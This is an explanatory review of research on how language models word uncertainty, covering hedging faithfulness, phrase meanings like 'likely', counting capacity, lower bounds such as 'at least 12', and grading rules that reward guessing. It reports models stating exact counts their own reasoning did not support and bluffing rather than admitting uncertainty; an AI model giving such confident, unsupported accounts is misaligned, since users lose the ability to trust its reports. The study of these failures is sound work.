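It is less clear how to score the decisiveness of a bound. Yona and colleagues limited their study to explicit hedges such as "I'm not sure". In their instructions, they split "either the first or second episode" into two claims, each with a decisiveness of 0.5. A judge that treated "at least 12" similarly might extract the claim "12" and treat "at least" as a hedge. A more literal judge would extract "at least 12" and rate it fully decisive. The same response can score very differently under these two readings, so anyone testing bounds has to choose one first.

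### Flat answers from unsure models

Yona and colleagues tested five Gemini and GPT models of the time on two sets of factual questions. Without special instructions, no model hedged any answer, although some had quite low confidence in many of their answers. To compare models, the researchers averaged faithfulness over ten levels of confidence, giving each level equal weight. On this measure, a model that always sounds certain and a model that hedges at random both score 0.5. The tested models scored 0.52 to 0.57.

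Instructions to hedge when uncertain helped a little. Gemini Ultra scored 0.70 on one set of questions and GPT-4 scored 0.63, but every other combination stayed below 0.60. In 2026, Yona and colleagues still put leading models' scores at 0.5 to 0.7, though they consider prompting, fine-tuning and adjusting a model's internal values promising.

In one published example, a model was asked how many episodes a BBC drama has and answered five. When the prompt encouraged hedging, it added "As of my last update in 2023" but again answered five, without giving an upper or lower bound.

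Another prompt told the models to give a less specific answer if they were unsure of the details, which for a count could mean a range or a bound. The scores stayed at 0.51 to 0.54. But the score is a poor test of that strategy because it weights all confidence levels equally. Suppose a model replaces most of its low-confidence exact answers with less specific ones it is confident in, and states every answer without hedging. The few low-confidence answers that remain still determine the score at the low confidence levels, so the average hardly changes, even though the model now makes far fewer claims that it would contradict.

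### Faithful and false

A faithful response can still be false. In 2024, Yona and colleagues gave the example of a model that has learned a falsehood from conspiracy forums and is certain of it. Calibration would require the model to hedge the claim, but the hedge would misrepresent how sure the model is.

Their 2026 paper calls such confident errors "honest mistakes" and argues that only more knowledge can remove them. It favors the more modest goal because models are bad at identifying which of their answers are wrong. In a simulation with a fairly typical confidence signal, a model that declined to answer when too unsure could cut its error rate from 25% to 5% only by giving up 52% of its correct answers, which a model that hedges can keep.

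A faithful "I'm sure" means that the model would probably give the same answer if asked again, which is useful to the reader only if the answers it repeats are usually right.

### Whether "likely" has a stable meaning

A model could also score badly because it uses words differently from people. If it consistently wrote "likely" only when it was almost certain, a user who knew this could still interpret the word. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, looked for consistent patterns like this in 13 models on 11 datasets.

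They told each model to hedge its answers with at most one phrase per sentence, and another model picked out the phrases. They then estimated the answering model's confidence in each sentence from 20 more responses and averaged the results:

value of a phrase = total confidence in the sentences that contain it / number of those sentences

Each phrase gets a separate value for every model and dataset, as long as the model used it at least ten times. Sentences without a hedge get a value too.

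If a phrase has a stable meaning, its value should predict the model's confidence in new sentences that contain it. On new questions from the same dataset, the predictions were off by 0.08 to 0.16 on average, depending on the model. With values taken from a different dataset, the error rose to between 0.12 and 0.29. Some of the values for Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, show how far a phrase can move:

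| Phrase | Hard factual questions (SimpleQA) | Spotting false answers (HaluEval) | Science exam questions (SciQ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Probably" | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| "Likely" | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.96 |
| "Might" | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.86 |
| "Possibly" | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.86 |

"Possibly" in a science answer went with much more confidence than "probably" in an answer to a hard factual question.

The order of the phrases was more consistent across datasets, but much of that consistency came from the unhedged sentences. For 11 of the 13 models, the rankings on different datasets had an average correlation of at least 0.68. When Liu and Cohan left out the unhedged sentences, the correlation dropped from 0.83 to 0.33 for GPT-5 and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B, though it rose for two models. Whether a model hedged at all was often more informative than which hedge it chose.

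Some of this drift could occur without any change in meaning. If a model used "likely" for every confidence level from 0.5 to 1, its average confidence when using the word would be near 1 on easy questions and much lower on hard ones. The instruction to hedge may also have led the models to hedge unnecessarily. Qwen3-32B wrote that the gas in carbonated drinks is "likely" carbon dioxide, although its measured confidence was 1. In either case, a user can't turn "likely" into a number without knowing how hard the model found the question.

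The phrases in the table all express likelihood. "At least" has a more definite literal meaning, so its interpretation can vary less, but a model could still write "at least 12" with very different degrees of confidence that the true count is 12 or more.

### Phrases fitted to correct answers

Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, compared models' phrases with people's. From studies in psychology and decision science, they compiled the probabilities that people attach to 115 phrases, with an average of 336 ratings per phrase. For each model, they then fitted a value to every phrase so that the values predicted as well as possible which answers were correct. These are some of the results for GPT-4o on the science exam questions:

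| Phrase | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| "Absolutely certain" | 0.920 | 1.000 |
| "I think" | 0.630 | 0.710 |
| "Almost certain" | 0.920 | 0.677 |
| "Very likely" | 0.853 | 0.355 |
| "Likely" | 0.655 | 0.000 |

People consider "very likely" much stronger than "I think", but for GPT-4o the order is reversed.

Every GPT-4o value that Duan and colleagues list is a multiple of 1/31, rounded to three decimals, and the values run from exactly 0 to exactly 1. This pattern suggests that someone stretched the fitted values to fill the scale. If so, a value of 0.355 does not mean a 35.5% chance of being correct, and the value of 0 for "likely" does not mean that GPT-4o was never right when it used that word. In that case, only the order of the phrases can be compared with people's.

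People's values also predicted errors badly in some cases. On a set of school maths problems, they ranked a correct GPT-4o answer above a wrong one only about 41% of the time, which is worse than chance. With the fitted values, this rose to about 60%.

Liu and Cohan's value of 0.96 for "likely" came from the same science dataset but a different model. The results can also differ because Liu and Cohan measured how often a model repeats an answer, while Duan and colleagues measured whether the answer was right.

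### Wording when the evidence is incomplete

*Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi, 2026) tested whether a model's wording fits the evidence it has. In one story, a stamp is in a yellow, a white or a black case, and it is not in the black one. This evidence supports saying only that the stamp *might* be in the yellow case. If the story also rules out the white case, the evidence supports saying that the stamp *is* in the yellow case.

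They gave Qwen3-4B, a small open model, 300 stories that left the answer open and 150 that settled it. The model answered each story in three ways. It almost always expressed certainty when the story settled the answer, but it often did so when the story didn't:

| Way of answering | What counted as certain | Wrongly certain in open stories |
|---|---|---|
| Completing a sentence such as "The stamp…" | A flat statement such as "is" | 14% |
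| Answering, with the option "I don't know" | Any answer other than "I don't know" | 27% |
| Rating confidence from 1 to 5 | 5 | 80% |

The 14% leaves out 61 of the 300 responses. In 17 of these the model repeated the clues, and in the other 44 it listed the possible places. Listing the possibilities is a sensible way to report incomplete evidence, much like giving a range for a count, but it does not raise the accuracy figure.

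The 80% may partly reflect the prompt, which asked how confident the model was in the answer to the yes-or-no question without having it answer first. Someone certain that the clues don't settle the matter might also choose 5. Since the model chose 5 for most stories of both kinds, its scores carried little information however we interpret them.

Mazzaccara and colleagues used transcoders to see what happened inside the model. Transcoders are separately trained networks that break a layer's computation into features, each of which tends to respond to a particular pattern. The researchers looked for features that were more active in one kind of story and also made words like "is" or "might" more probable.

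"Might" depended on a small group of features specific to the open stories, while "is" came from a broad mix of features active in both kinds of story. The researchers conclude that certainty is the model's default and that uncertainty has to override it. In the wrong answers, the features for uncertainty were less active than usual.

Experiments that changed the features supported this explanation. When the researchers switched off the 20 strongest uncertainty features, correct answers to open stories fell from 99% to 0%. Switching off the 20 strongest certainty features had no effect on the settled stories. Amplifying the uncertainty features by a factor of 2.5 corrected 32 of 34 wrongly certain sentences. Amplifying them by a factor of three also turned 30 of 82 unjustified answers into "I don't know", but it lowered only one of 241 wrong scores of 5.

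This is good evidence that the features influence the wording, but it doesn't provide a ready-made way to fix overconfidence. In the stories, the researchers amplified the features only where they already knew the model was wrong, and the same change could add unnecessary hedging to a story whose facts are settled. When they amplified the features for all 140 questions about probable and improbable events in a separate test, the model became less certain even about some of the probable ones. They also studied only one small model with its reasoning mode off, and they cite work in which larger models and step-by-step reasoning reduce overconfidence.

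None of the stories involved counting. If the same default applies to counts, the model writes "12" with no qualifier unless something in it represents that some pages are unread.

### Twenty answers that differ

Suppose an assistant has read a whole document and is sampled 20 times for a count, giving 12 in nine samples, 13 in six and 15 in five. The table shows scores for some possible responses. Bounds have their literal meaning, unhedged claims have a decisiveness of 1, and "probably" has a decisiveness of 0.7, the middle value in a survey of how people understand the word.

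| Response | Confidence | Decisiveness | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| "12" | 0.45 | 1 | 0.45 |
| "Probably 12" | 0.45 | 0.7 | 0.75 |
| "At least 12" | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "Probably at least 12" | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| "At least 13" | 0.55 | 1 | 0.55 |
| "12 to 15" | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Answering "12" without a hedge overstates the model's confidence, because 11 of the 20 samples contradict it. "At least 12" gives the highest lower bound that every sample supports. Adding "probably" to "12" improves the score, but adding it to "at least 12" understates the model's confidence.

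The score doesn't measure how much a response tells the user, so "12 to 15" does as well as "at least 12", and "at least 1" would too. "At least 12" is also weaker here than it looks, because it is based on the lowest of the assistant's conflicting counts.

### Twenty answers that agree

An assistant that has read 40 of 60 pages might report 12 errors in each of 20 sampled answers. Both "12" and "at least 12" would then get a perfect faithfulness score, although the 40 pages support only "at least 12".

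The test can favour the worse response. An unhedged "more than 12" is almost certainly true, but it gets a faithfulness of 0 because it contradicts every sample. "Probably 12" scores 0.7, lower than "12", although some doubt about the total is justified.

Each sample runs the same model on the same input, and only the random choice of tokens changes. If the model's probabilities are spread over several counts, the samples will differ, which shows that uncertainty. Pages the model hasn't read are missing from every run, so they lower every count in the same way and don't show up as differences between samples. Similarly, twenty people who count a crowd from the same photograph can agree closely even if the photograph cuts off a third of the square.

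The samples would vary if the assistant opened a different set of 40 pages each time, or if it sometimes estimated the total for all 60 pages. Otherwise, more samples would only make the estimate of the assistant's confidence in "12" more precise.

An unqualified "12" here would be an honest mistake, in the terms of Yona and colleagues' 2026 paper. The assistant can avoid it just by keeping track of where it stopped reading, without knowing what is on the unread pages. Yona and colleagues also argue that a single confidence score is not enough for good wording, because a model also has to identify why it is uncertain. In this case, the score doesn't even show that there is any uncertainty.

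A better test would change the evidence, as the stories about hidden objects do. A tester could give the assistant two documents with the same 12 errors, let it finish one but stop it 20 pages before the end of the other, and compare the wording of its answers. Sampling could still help if the tester also asked whether the assistant had read every page. If the assistant answers "no" 20 times and still reports a total of "12" each time, its answers to each question are consistent, but the total doesn't account for the pages it says it hasn't read.

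## How deployed assistants count and report quantities

An assistant that miscounts will report a wrong number, however carefully it words the answer. Researchers have tested how well models count letters, dots and objects in photographs, usually by asking for only a single number. This format makes answers easy to score, but it doesn't allow a model to answer with a bound.

### Counting one letter many times

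Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, gave 205 models sequences such as "a, a, a, a" and asked how often the letter occurred. The models couldn't use tools. Each got one sequence of every length, starting with a single item, until it was clearly failing. Dai and Fan then looked for the length that best separated mostly exact answers from mostly wrong ones. For a cut after the first k of n sequences, they calculated:

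log-likelihood = c₁ ln p₁ + (k − c₁) ln(1 − p₁) + c₂ ln p₂ + (n − k − c₂) ln(1 − p₂)

Here c₁ and c₂ are the numbers of exact answers before and after the cut, and p₁ and p₂ are the corresponding shares. p₁ must be above one half and p₂ below it. The cut with the highest value is the model's counting capacity.

The median capacity was 50 items. Claude Opus 4 with reasoning on had the highest capacity, at 627. Newer models don't always do better, and Claude Opus 5 reached 132 in the same mode. Accuracy typically fell from above 80% to below 20% as the number of items increased by a tenth of the capacity. In 77 models that Dai and Fan tested with reasoning both on and off, the median change in capacity was zero, although reasoning typically used over 200 times as many tokens.

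Dai and Fan attribute the lack of improvement to the items being identical. A model can write down a running total, but it can't tie that total to a particular "a" and continue from there. Errors in a document differ from one another, so an assistant can list them by page. An assistant that can count only 50 identical letters may therefore still keep track of more than 50 errors.

The instructions were to "return only one integer with no words, punctuation, or explanation", which rules out "at least 50". Nothing technical enforced this, and 8.6% of replies broke the format, mostly because they were blank or counted step by step. None of the nine categories in Dai and Fan's audit of these replies is for bounds, though a few replies with bounds could be among the 49 that added other text to an answer. The scoring would also have hidden bounds, because the program took the last whole number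 in each reply. It would have marked "at least 50" wrong for a sequence of 60, although the statement is true.

In its stored reasoning, one model counting 198 letters stopped its tally at 93, wrote that it had no precise way to verify the total, and added, "I'll settle on 198 as my count." The answer was correct, but the tally supported only "at least 93". Among 697 wrong answers with stored reasoning, Dai and Fan found 434 in which the number did not follow from the visible steps. Some providers show only a summary of a model's reasoning, so the full reasoning may have contained the missing steps.

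Dai and Fan also looked inside six open-weight models and found a rough signal of the total in the early layers, even after a model could no longer count accurately. The signal kept rising with the true count, at half its earlier rate or less, but it no longer produced an exact answer. Such a model may have enough information to answer "about 60" when it can't give the exact number. The study didn't test whether the models would give approximate answers if the format allowed it.

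### When "at least" would have been true

Adding "at least" to a wrong count makes it true only if the count is too low. In one test, 32 of Gemini 3.7 Flash's 47 errors beyond its capacity were exactly 100 too low, so "at least" would have made those answers true. The first version of Dai and Fan's *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability* describes Claude Sonnet 4.6 jumping to numbers such as 500, 1,000 or 2,000 after losing count, even when the true count was far away. A lower bound based on one of those guesses could easily be false.

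Many deployed assistants can run code, which counts reliably if it gets the right input. But when Dai and Fan had two models copy a sequence into a tool call, Gemini 3.7 Flash was exact only up to 420 items and Claude Sonnet 5 up to 448. Beyond those lengths, Gemini's copies were 50 to 200 items too short, and Claude's were up to 475 items too long. A program would count the items in either copy correctly but return the wrong total, with no indication that it might be wrong. Letting the program read the original file avoids this problem.

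### Dots and photographs

An informal test, *How AI Counts Things*, used pictures of dots and the question "how many objects are in this image?" The question as quoted sets no answer format, so a model could have written "at least 20" or "about 25". The article reports the numbers that the models gave and mentions no bounds. The testers read every answer themselves, but they were interested in the counts, and the article doesn't show how often a model qualified its count.

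Without reasoning, Grok's most common answer was 25 for every true count from 25 to 35. With reasoning, it divided the picture into regions, counted the dots in each and added the counts. For a picture of 26 dots, it counted 4, 5, 6, 5 and 3 and correctly added these to get 23, but it had missed three dots, probably at the edges of the regions. When the testers coloured the dots in groups, Grok counted all 26.

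The article also tested four reasoning models on pictures with six different totals, forty times each. GPT-5.5 gave the exact answer every time. The other three gave varying answers that were usually too low, although some of Qwen's went as high as 100. "At least 23" would have been true of Grok's picture, but "at least 100" would have been false for every picture the article describes.

Jia, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Give the Model a Finger*, ran a more controlled test of nine models on dots and photographs. In the direct condition, the models had to answer with a single number. The most dots a model could count exactly at least 80% of the time was 3 for Grok 4.20 and 150 for both Gemini 3.7 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Above 150, the two Gemini models tended to undercount. On photographs of 8 to 80 objects, the best model was exact only 52% of the time.

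In another condition, the models placed a numbered tag on each object, which let Jia and colleagues see how a count went wrong. A model could omit an object, tag it twice or put a tag where there was nothing to count (a phantom). These errors determine whether the number of tags is too high or too low:

number of tags − true count = duplicates + phantoms − omissions

The table applies this formula to four models. All figures except those in the last column are per 100 real objects.

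| Model | Omitted | Duplicates | Phantoms | Total tags | Answer matched number of tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 79.4 | 2.2 | 31.9 | 55 | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78.0 | 8.1 | 55.2 | 85 | 51% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 14.5 | 1.3 | 12.6 | 99 | 90% |
| Grok 4.5 | 47.4 | 10.2 | 100.4 | 163 | 37% |

If each model had reported its number of tags as a lower bound, the bound would usually have been correct for GPT-5 mini and often wrong for Grok 4.5. Gemini's total was nearly right on average, but omissions and phantoms need not cancel out in every picture. A badly aimed tag counts as both an omission and a phantom, so it raises both columns without changing the total. Grok's answers may have been more accurate than its tags, since the two matched in only 37% of cases.

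### One D in "DEEPSEEK"

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes a short test that asks how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK" (the correct answer is 1). The prompt includes the instruction "If you know, just say the number with no commentary." DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. Meta AI and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did similarly badly, with some answers as high as 6 and 7.

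The prompt allows "I don't know" but not a bound, which would count as commentary. A bound wouldn't have helped much anyway, because "at least 2" is as false as "2", and "at least 1" is an odd thing to write about a fully visible eight-letter word. The variation between trials was a sign that DeepSeek-V3 was unsure, but someone who asked only once would have seen a single exact number.

### Instructions from developers

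Developers can also influence how an assistant counts through its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before a conversation. On 8 May, Willison (2025) quoted a passage from Claude's system prompt that requires Claude to number each word, letter or character before answering when someone asks for a count. The passage doesn't cover what Claude should do when it can't finish a count.

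Kalai and colleagues tried Claude 3.7 Sonnet on Anthropic's website one day later. If the instruction applied there, their request for no commentary may have made the model less likely to count explicitly.

Numbering the items doesn't always help. In the experiment by Jia and colleagues, numbering raised Claude Sonnet 5's rate of exact answers from 74% to 82% on photographs of 2 to 10 objects but lowered it from 72% to 62% on dots, though neither change was statistically clear.

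Some Claude models also count explicitly when told not to. In 400 of 460 replies in one of Dai and Fan's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote out its counting until it reached the length limit, although the instructions asked for only an integer. Dai and Fan supplied their own system prompt, so this behavior presumably came from training.

Developers' published rules on uncertainty are more general. Anthropic's constitution, which describes how the company wants Claude to think and behave, sets high standards of honesty. The commentary *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework* lists "Calibrated" as one of these standards. A calibrated assistant could hardly report a partial count as the total, but it could still choose among "at least 12", "probably more than 12" and a range.

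OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the company's formal framework for model behaviour. An outline of the February 2025 version in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists "Express uncertainty" as a guideline, which gives it less authority than the user-level rule to avoid factual, reasoning and formatting errors. An assistant could follow this guideline, too, with any of several wordings.

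### No figures on how often assistants write "at least"

No published study appears to measure how often assistants write "at least N", or whether they had counted anything when they did. The closest evidence is the population forecast in which GPT-5.1 gave a range without being asked, but Qin and Andriushchenko don't report how often models do this.

Searching a large collection of conversations for "at least" would show how often assistants use the phrase but not why. An assistant may write "at least 12" because it stopped counting early, because it is repeating a bound from a document, or because 12 is enough to answer the question. To tell these apart, a researcher needs to know what the assistant had inspected and what the true total was.

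### An audit of the wording

A researcher could create that knowledge by planting errors in documents and controlling how much of each one an assistant can read. The audit needs at least three kinds of material:

| Material | What the assistant has to go on | Suitable answers |
|---|---|---|
| Fully counted | It has read all 60 pages and found all 12 errors | "12" |
| Partly inspected | It has found 12 errors in 40 pages, and the other 20 won't open | "At least 12", or "12 in the first 40 pages" |
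| Uncounted | It has only an editor's note that the document contains many errors | "I don't know the number" |

The assistant would then get the same question, "How many errors does the document contain?", with no instructions about format. The researcher would record the exact wording of each answer and classify it as a bare number, a lower bound, an approximation, a range, an expression of doubt, a partial count or a refusal to give a number. The researcher should separate a bare "at least 12" from "at least 12, because I couldn't open the last 20 pages", which gives the reason for the bound.

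Some of the partly inspected documents should have no errors on the last 20 pages. An unqualified "12" would then be correct by luck, and scoring only its accuracy would miss the lack of a qualification. The researcher should also check the log of pages opened, since an assistant may claim to have read the whole document when it hasn't.

The fully counted documents need a different check. The researcher should first confirm that the assistant can reliably count that many errors, because reading every page doesn't give it the correct total if it miscounts. Runs in which it still miscounts belong in a separate group.

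A second set of runs should ask whether the document has more than ten errors, because an assistant that knows the total might still answer with a bound. Combining these answers with the answers to "how many" would make "at least" seem a less reliable sign of an incomplete count than it is for "how many" questions alone.

Researchers studying deployed assistants should test the products people use, with their normal tools and system prompts, and check which model is answering. When Dai and Fan tested a reseller that advertised several GPT and Grok models, every model name they could scan led to the same small OpenAI model.

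### Using the results to interpret "at least"

Suppose, with invented figures, that the audit finds "at least" in 40% of answers when the assistant doesn't know the count and in 10% when it does. Suppose also that assistants don't know the count in 30% of the cases that users bring them. In 1,000 such cases, the answers would divide like this:

| Answer | Count known | Count unknown | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
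| Contains "at least" | 70 | 120 | 190 |
| Does not | 630 | 180 | 810 |
| Total | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |

Of the 190 answers with "at least", 120 come from an assistant that doesn't know the count:

P(unknown given "at least") = (0.4 × 0.3) / (0.4 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7) = 0.12 / 0.19 = 63%

In this example, the phrase "at least" raises the probability that the count is unknown from 30% to 63%, while its absence lowers the probability only to 22% (180 of 810). A reader who watched only for that phrase would miss 60% of the unknown counts.

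The result depends heavily on how often assistants use "at least" for counts they know. If they did so in 30% of those cases instead of 10%, the phrase would raise the probability that the count is unknown only from 30% to 36%. The result also depends on the share of counts that are unknown, which would probably be higher for long documents than for short lists. That share has to come from real use, because in the audit the researcher decides how many documents of each kind to include.

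A small audit would also leave the answer uncertain. With 100 known and 100 unknown cases, rates of 40% and 10% would give a ratio of 4, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2.1 to 7.5. The 63% estimate could then be anywhere from 48% to 76%, even if the 30% share were exactly right. With 1,000 cases of each kind, the range would narrow to 58%–68%.

The calculation treats partly inspected and uncounted documents alike because the total is unknown in both. A user who wants to rely on the 12 in "at least 12" needs to know how often assistants write "at least" for each kind of document. If the rates were equal, the user could still infer from the phrase that the assistant didn't know the total, but not whether it had found 12 errors or none.

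## How training shapes the choice between exact and bounded answers

Training makes high-scoring answers more probable, so it largely determines how often a model writes "at least 12" for an unfinished count. If a test gives one point for the exact total and nothing for any other reply, a model scores highest by always giving a total.

In their 2025 preprint, Kalai and colleagues argue that most tests of language models score each answer as right or wrong and count "I don't know" as wrong. They compare the models to students who bluff on a written exam, putting "September 30" when an honest answer would be "Sometime in autumn".

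When "I don't know" scores 0 and a correct answer scores 1, guessing can earn a higher expected score than admitting uncertainty, because at least one possible answer has some chance of being correct. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but "I don't know" may still score lower under its scoring guide than a fair answer that contains invented details.

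*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) compares two models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost all of them and got more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer, yet o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy.

Developers use such scores to choose training data, methods and models, so a test can influence a model that never trained on it. Kalai and colleagues did not train models under different grading rules to measure this influence, so their argument shows what the rules reward but not how much they contribute to a model's guessing.

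### Exact guesses from pretraining

Models tend to guess even before the stage of training that grades their answers. Kalai and colleagues show that pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next word, can lead it to make false statements even if the training text contains no errors. An obituary usually gives an exact date of birth, so the model learns to write one. If someone's birthday appears only once in the text, the model has little basis for telling the right date from the other 364.

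In a simplified setting, Kalai and colleagues prove that a model's error rate on such facts is at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in its training data. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The proof assumes that the facts follow no pattern and that the model is well calibrated, which pretraining encourages. (They attribute wrong letter counts to a different cause: models process tokens instead of letters.)

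Adding examples of "I don't know" to the training text doesn't remove the problem, since the result holds for text that already contains many of them. One reason may be that these examples record what their writers didn't know rather than what the model doesn't know.

Something similar probably happens with totals. Most people who write that a document contains 12 errors have counted them. A model trained on their sentences can learn to state an exact number without counting.

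### A penalty for wrong answers

Exam boards have long discouraged guessing by taking marks off for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues propose the same for models. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs L points. A model whose answer has a probability p of being correct should give it only if:

p − (1 − p) × L > 0

This holds when p is greater than L / (1 + L). To make models answer only above a chosen confidence t, the tester therefore sets the penalty at:

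L = t / (1 − t)

A threshold of 50% requires a penalty of 1 point, 75% requires 3 and 90% requires 9. (The preprint prints 2 for the 75% threshold, but its own formula gives 3, as does the 2026 paper.)

Kalai and colleagues also want the question to state the scoring rule, which they call an open rubric. A model can then guess when wrong answers carry no penalty and decline to answer when the penalty is high, as a student would.

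In a test of the effect, four models answered the SimpleQA questions with and without a simple check against invented answers. With the check, the model answered each question twice and then judged whether its two answers were consistent. It gave the first answer if they were and declined to answer if they weren't. The table shows average scores per question before and after adding the check.

| Model | Accuracy, scoring not stated | No penalty, scoring stated | Penalty of 1, scoring stated |
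|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check lowered every model's ordinary accuracy, so a developer who looked only at that score would reject it. But the check helped every model when the rule was stated.

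The middle column makes the check look slightly better than it is. When the rule told the models never to decline, Kalai and colleagues replaced the check with one that picked the better of the two answers. Much of the gain also came from the penalty alone, since the check still raised all four scores when the researchers subtracted a point for each error without telling the models.

With penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models had negative scores without the check. They would have scored higher by answering "I don't know" every time. The question stated the penalty, but that was evidently not enough to make them cautious.

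### How to grade a bound

Kalai and colleagues sort every reply into correct, incorrect or "I don't know", and acknowledge that this leaves out hedged answers. They do not discuss lower bounds in their papers, but the argument extends to them easily.

In the earlier example, the assistant has found 12 errors and has 20 pages left to read. Under the same assumptions, 17 and 18 are the most likely totals, each with a 16% chance. The table gives the expected score of several replies under three grading rules.

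| Reply | Chance that it is true | Exact total required | Exact total required, errors cost 1 | Any true statement accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "18" | 16% | 0.16 | −0.68 | 0.16 |
| "12" | 0.2% | 0.00 | −1.00 | 0.00 |
| "At least 12" | 100% | 0 | −1 or 0 | 1 |
| "At least 1" | 100% | 0 | −1 or 0 | 1 |
| "I don't know" | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the grader accepts only the exact total, "18" is the best reply, although it is wrong five times out of six. "At least 12" gets no credit, even though it is the only informative reply in the table that is certain to be true. Training on this rule would favour a precise guess over both the partial count and the bound.

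The penalty for wrong answers removes the incentive to guess, but it creates a new problem for bounded answers. A strict grader would mark "at least 12" wrong and deduct a point, which makes it worse than "I don't know". A more lenient grader would treat it as a refusal to answer. Either way, the assistant gains nothing by reporting the 12 errors it found.

Grading that accepts any true statement gives credit for correct bounds, but it gives "at least 1" as much credit as "at least 12". A model trained this way could score perfectly by making its bounds as weak as possible. A useful score therefore has to give more credit to true answers that are more informative.

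### Training on the detail that a model's answers share

Ellinger and Groh (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, use a score of this kind and train models to give less detailed answers when they are unsure of the details. Granularity is how specific an answer is. For example, naming a day is more specific than naming a year, as is naming a city rather than a country.

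If a model gives two different dates in 1879 for Albert Einstein's birth, the consistency check that Kalai and colleagues used makes it decline to answer. Ellinger and Groh address this weakness by training the model to answer "1879" instead.

They took 1,640 well-known people from a Wikipedia list and asked when and where each was born and, where applicable, died. For each model, they built the training examples as follows:

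1. Ask the model the same question 20 times, with settings that let its answers vary.
2. Convert each date into its day, month, year, decade and century, and each place into its city, region, country and continent.
3. Find the finest value that at least 16 of the 20 answers share.
4. Rewrite the model's own answers so that they state only this value.

If at least 16 answers were usable but no value reached the threshold, the training example was "I don't know". Questions with fewer usable answers were dropped.

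The same recipe produced very different mixes of training examples for the four models. LFM2.5-1.2B, the smallest, had 89 examples with an exact day and 748 with "I don't know". Gemma 4 31B, the largest, had 1,318 with an exact day and 105 with "I don't know". The other two models were Ministral 3 3B and Qwen3.5-9B.

The target values can be wrong. Gemma gave 1898 as Harold Urey's birth year in all 20 samples, so the method treated 1898 as well supported. Urey was born in 1893, but the fine-tuned model still answered 1898.

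Ellinger and Groh added a second set of examples from GRANOLA-EQ, whose questions come with correct answers at several levels of detail. For instance, a question about who wrote *The Golden Gate* can be answered with "Alistair MacLean", "a Scottish novelist" or "a novelist". They checked whether a model gave each correct answer a higher probability than 20 wrong ones of the same kind, under three wordings of the question. They then trained the model on the most specific answer that passed, provided all the more general ones passed too. This set supplied only 69 to 85 examples per model and 5% of the weight in training.

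### What a correct year is worth

To score an answer, Ellinger and Groh measure how much it narrows down the possibilities:

gain = log(initial range / remaining range) / log(initial range / finest range)

For dates, the initial range is 1,000 years and the narrowest is one day. A correct year narrows 1,000 years to one, so its gain is log(1,000) / log(365,000), or 0.54. A correct day has a gain of 1.

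A correct answer scores its gain, a wrong answer scores −1 and no answer scores 0. If an answer has a probability p of being correct, its expected score is:

p × gain − (1 − p)

Suppose a model is 60% sure of the day and 95% sure of the year. Giving the day has an expected score of 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 = 0.20. Giving the year has an expected score of 0.95 × 0.54 − 0.05 = 0.46. The year is the better answer, although it contains less information.

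Setting the expected score to zero gives the confidence a model needs before it should answer at each level, which is 1 / (1 + gain):

| Answer | Gain if correct | Confidence needed to beat "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| Day | 1.00 | 50% |
| Month | 0.73 | 58% |
| Year | 0.54 | 65% |
| Decade | 0.36 | 74% |
| Century | 0.18 | 85% |

A coarse answer receives less reward than a precise one when it is right and the same penalty when it is wrong, so it is worth giving only if it is more likely to be right. This also limits how much reward a model can gain by giving vague answers.

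### Results for dates and places

Ellinger and Groh compared each fine-tuned model with the original model and several alternatives. They prompted the original model to say "IDK" when uncertain and, separately, to give a broader answer when unsure of the details. In a method called DRAG, the model combined its 20 sampled answers into the most specific one consistent with them. The last method reduced every answer to the same level of detail, such as the year. They chose the level that scored best on the test questions, which no deployed system could do.

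The table gives average scores multiplied by 100. It leaves out the "IDK" prompt, which usually helped only a little.

| Model and question | Original | Prompt for broader answers | DRAG | Best fixed level | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM, dates | −73.5 | −74.4 | −35.8 | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| Ministral, dates | −23.8 | −20.4 | −32.6 | 15.0 | 29.6 |
| Qwen, dates | 20.0 | 21.6 | 36.1 | 29.3 | 37.5 |
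| Gemma, dates | −2.6 | 7.4 | 20.0 | 29.9 | 15.5 |
| LFM, places | −34.1 | −33.5 | −34.7 | −7.8 | 9.5 |
| Ministral, places | −12.0 | −25.2 | 16.6 | −4.0 | 4.8 |
| Qwen, places | −19.3 | −17.3 | 18.0 | −7.8 | 12.5 |
| Gemma, places | 19.2 | 33.0 | 19.7 | 19.2 | 16.5 |

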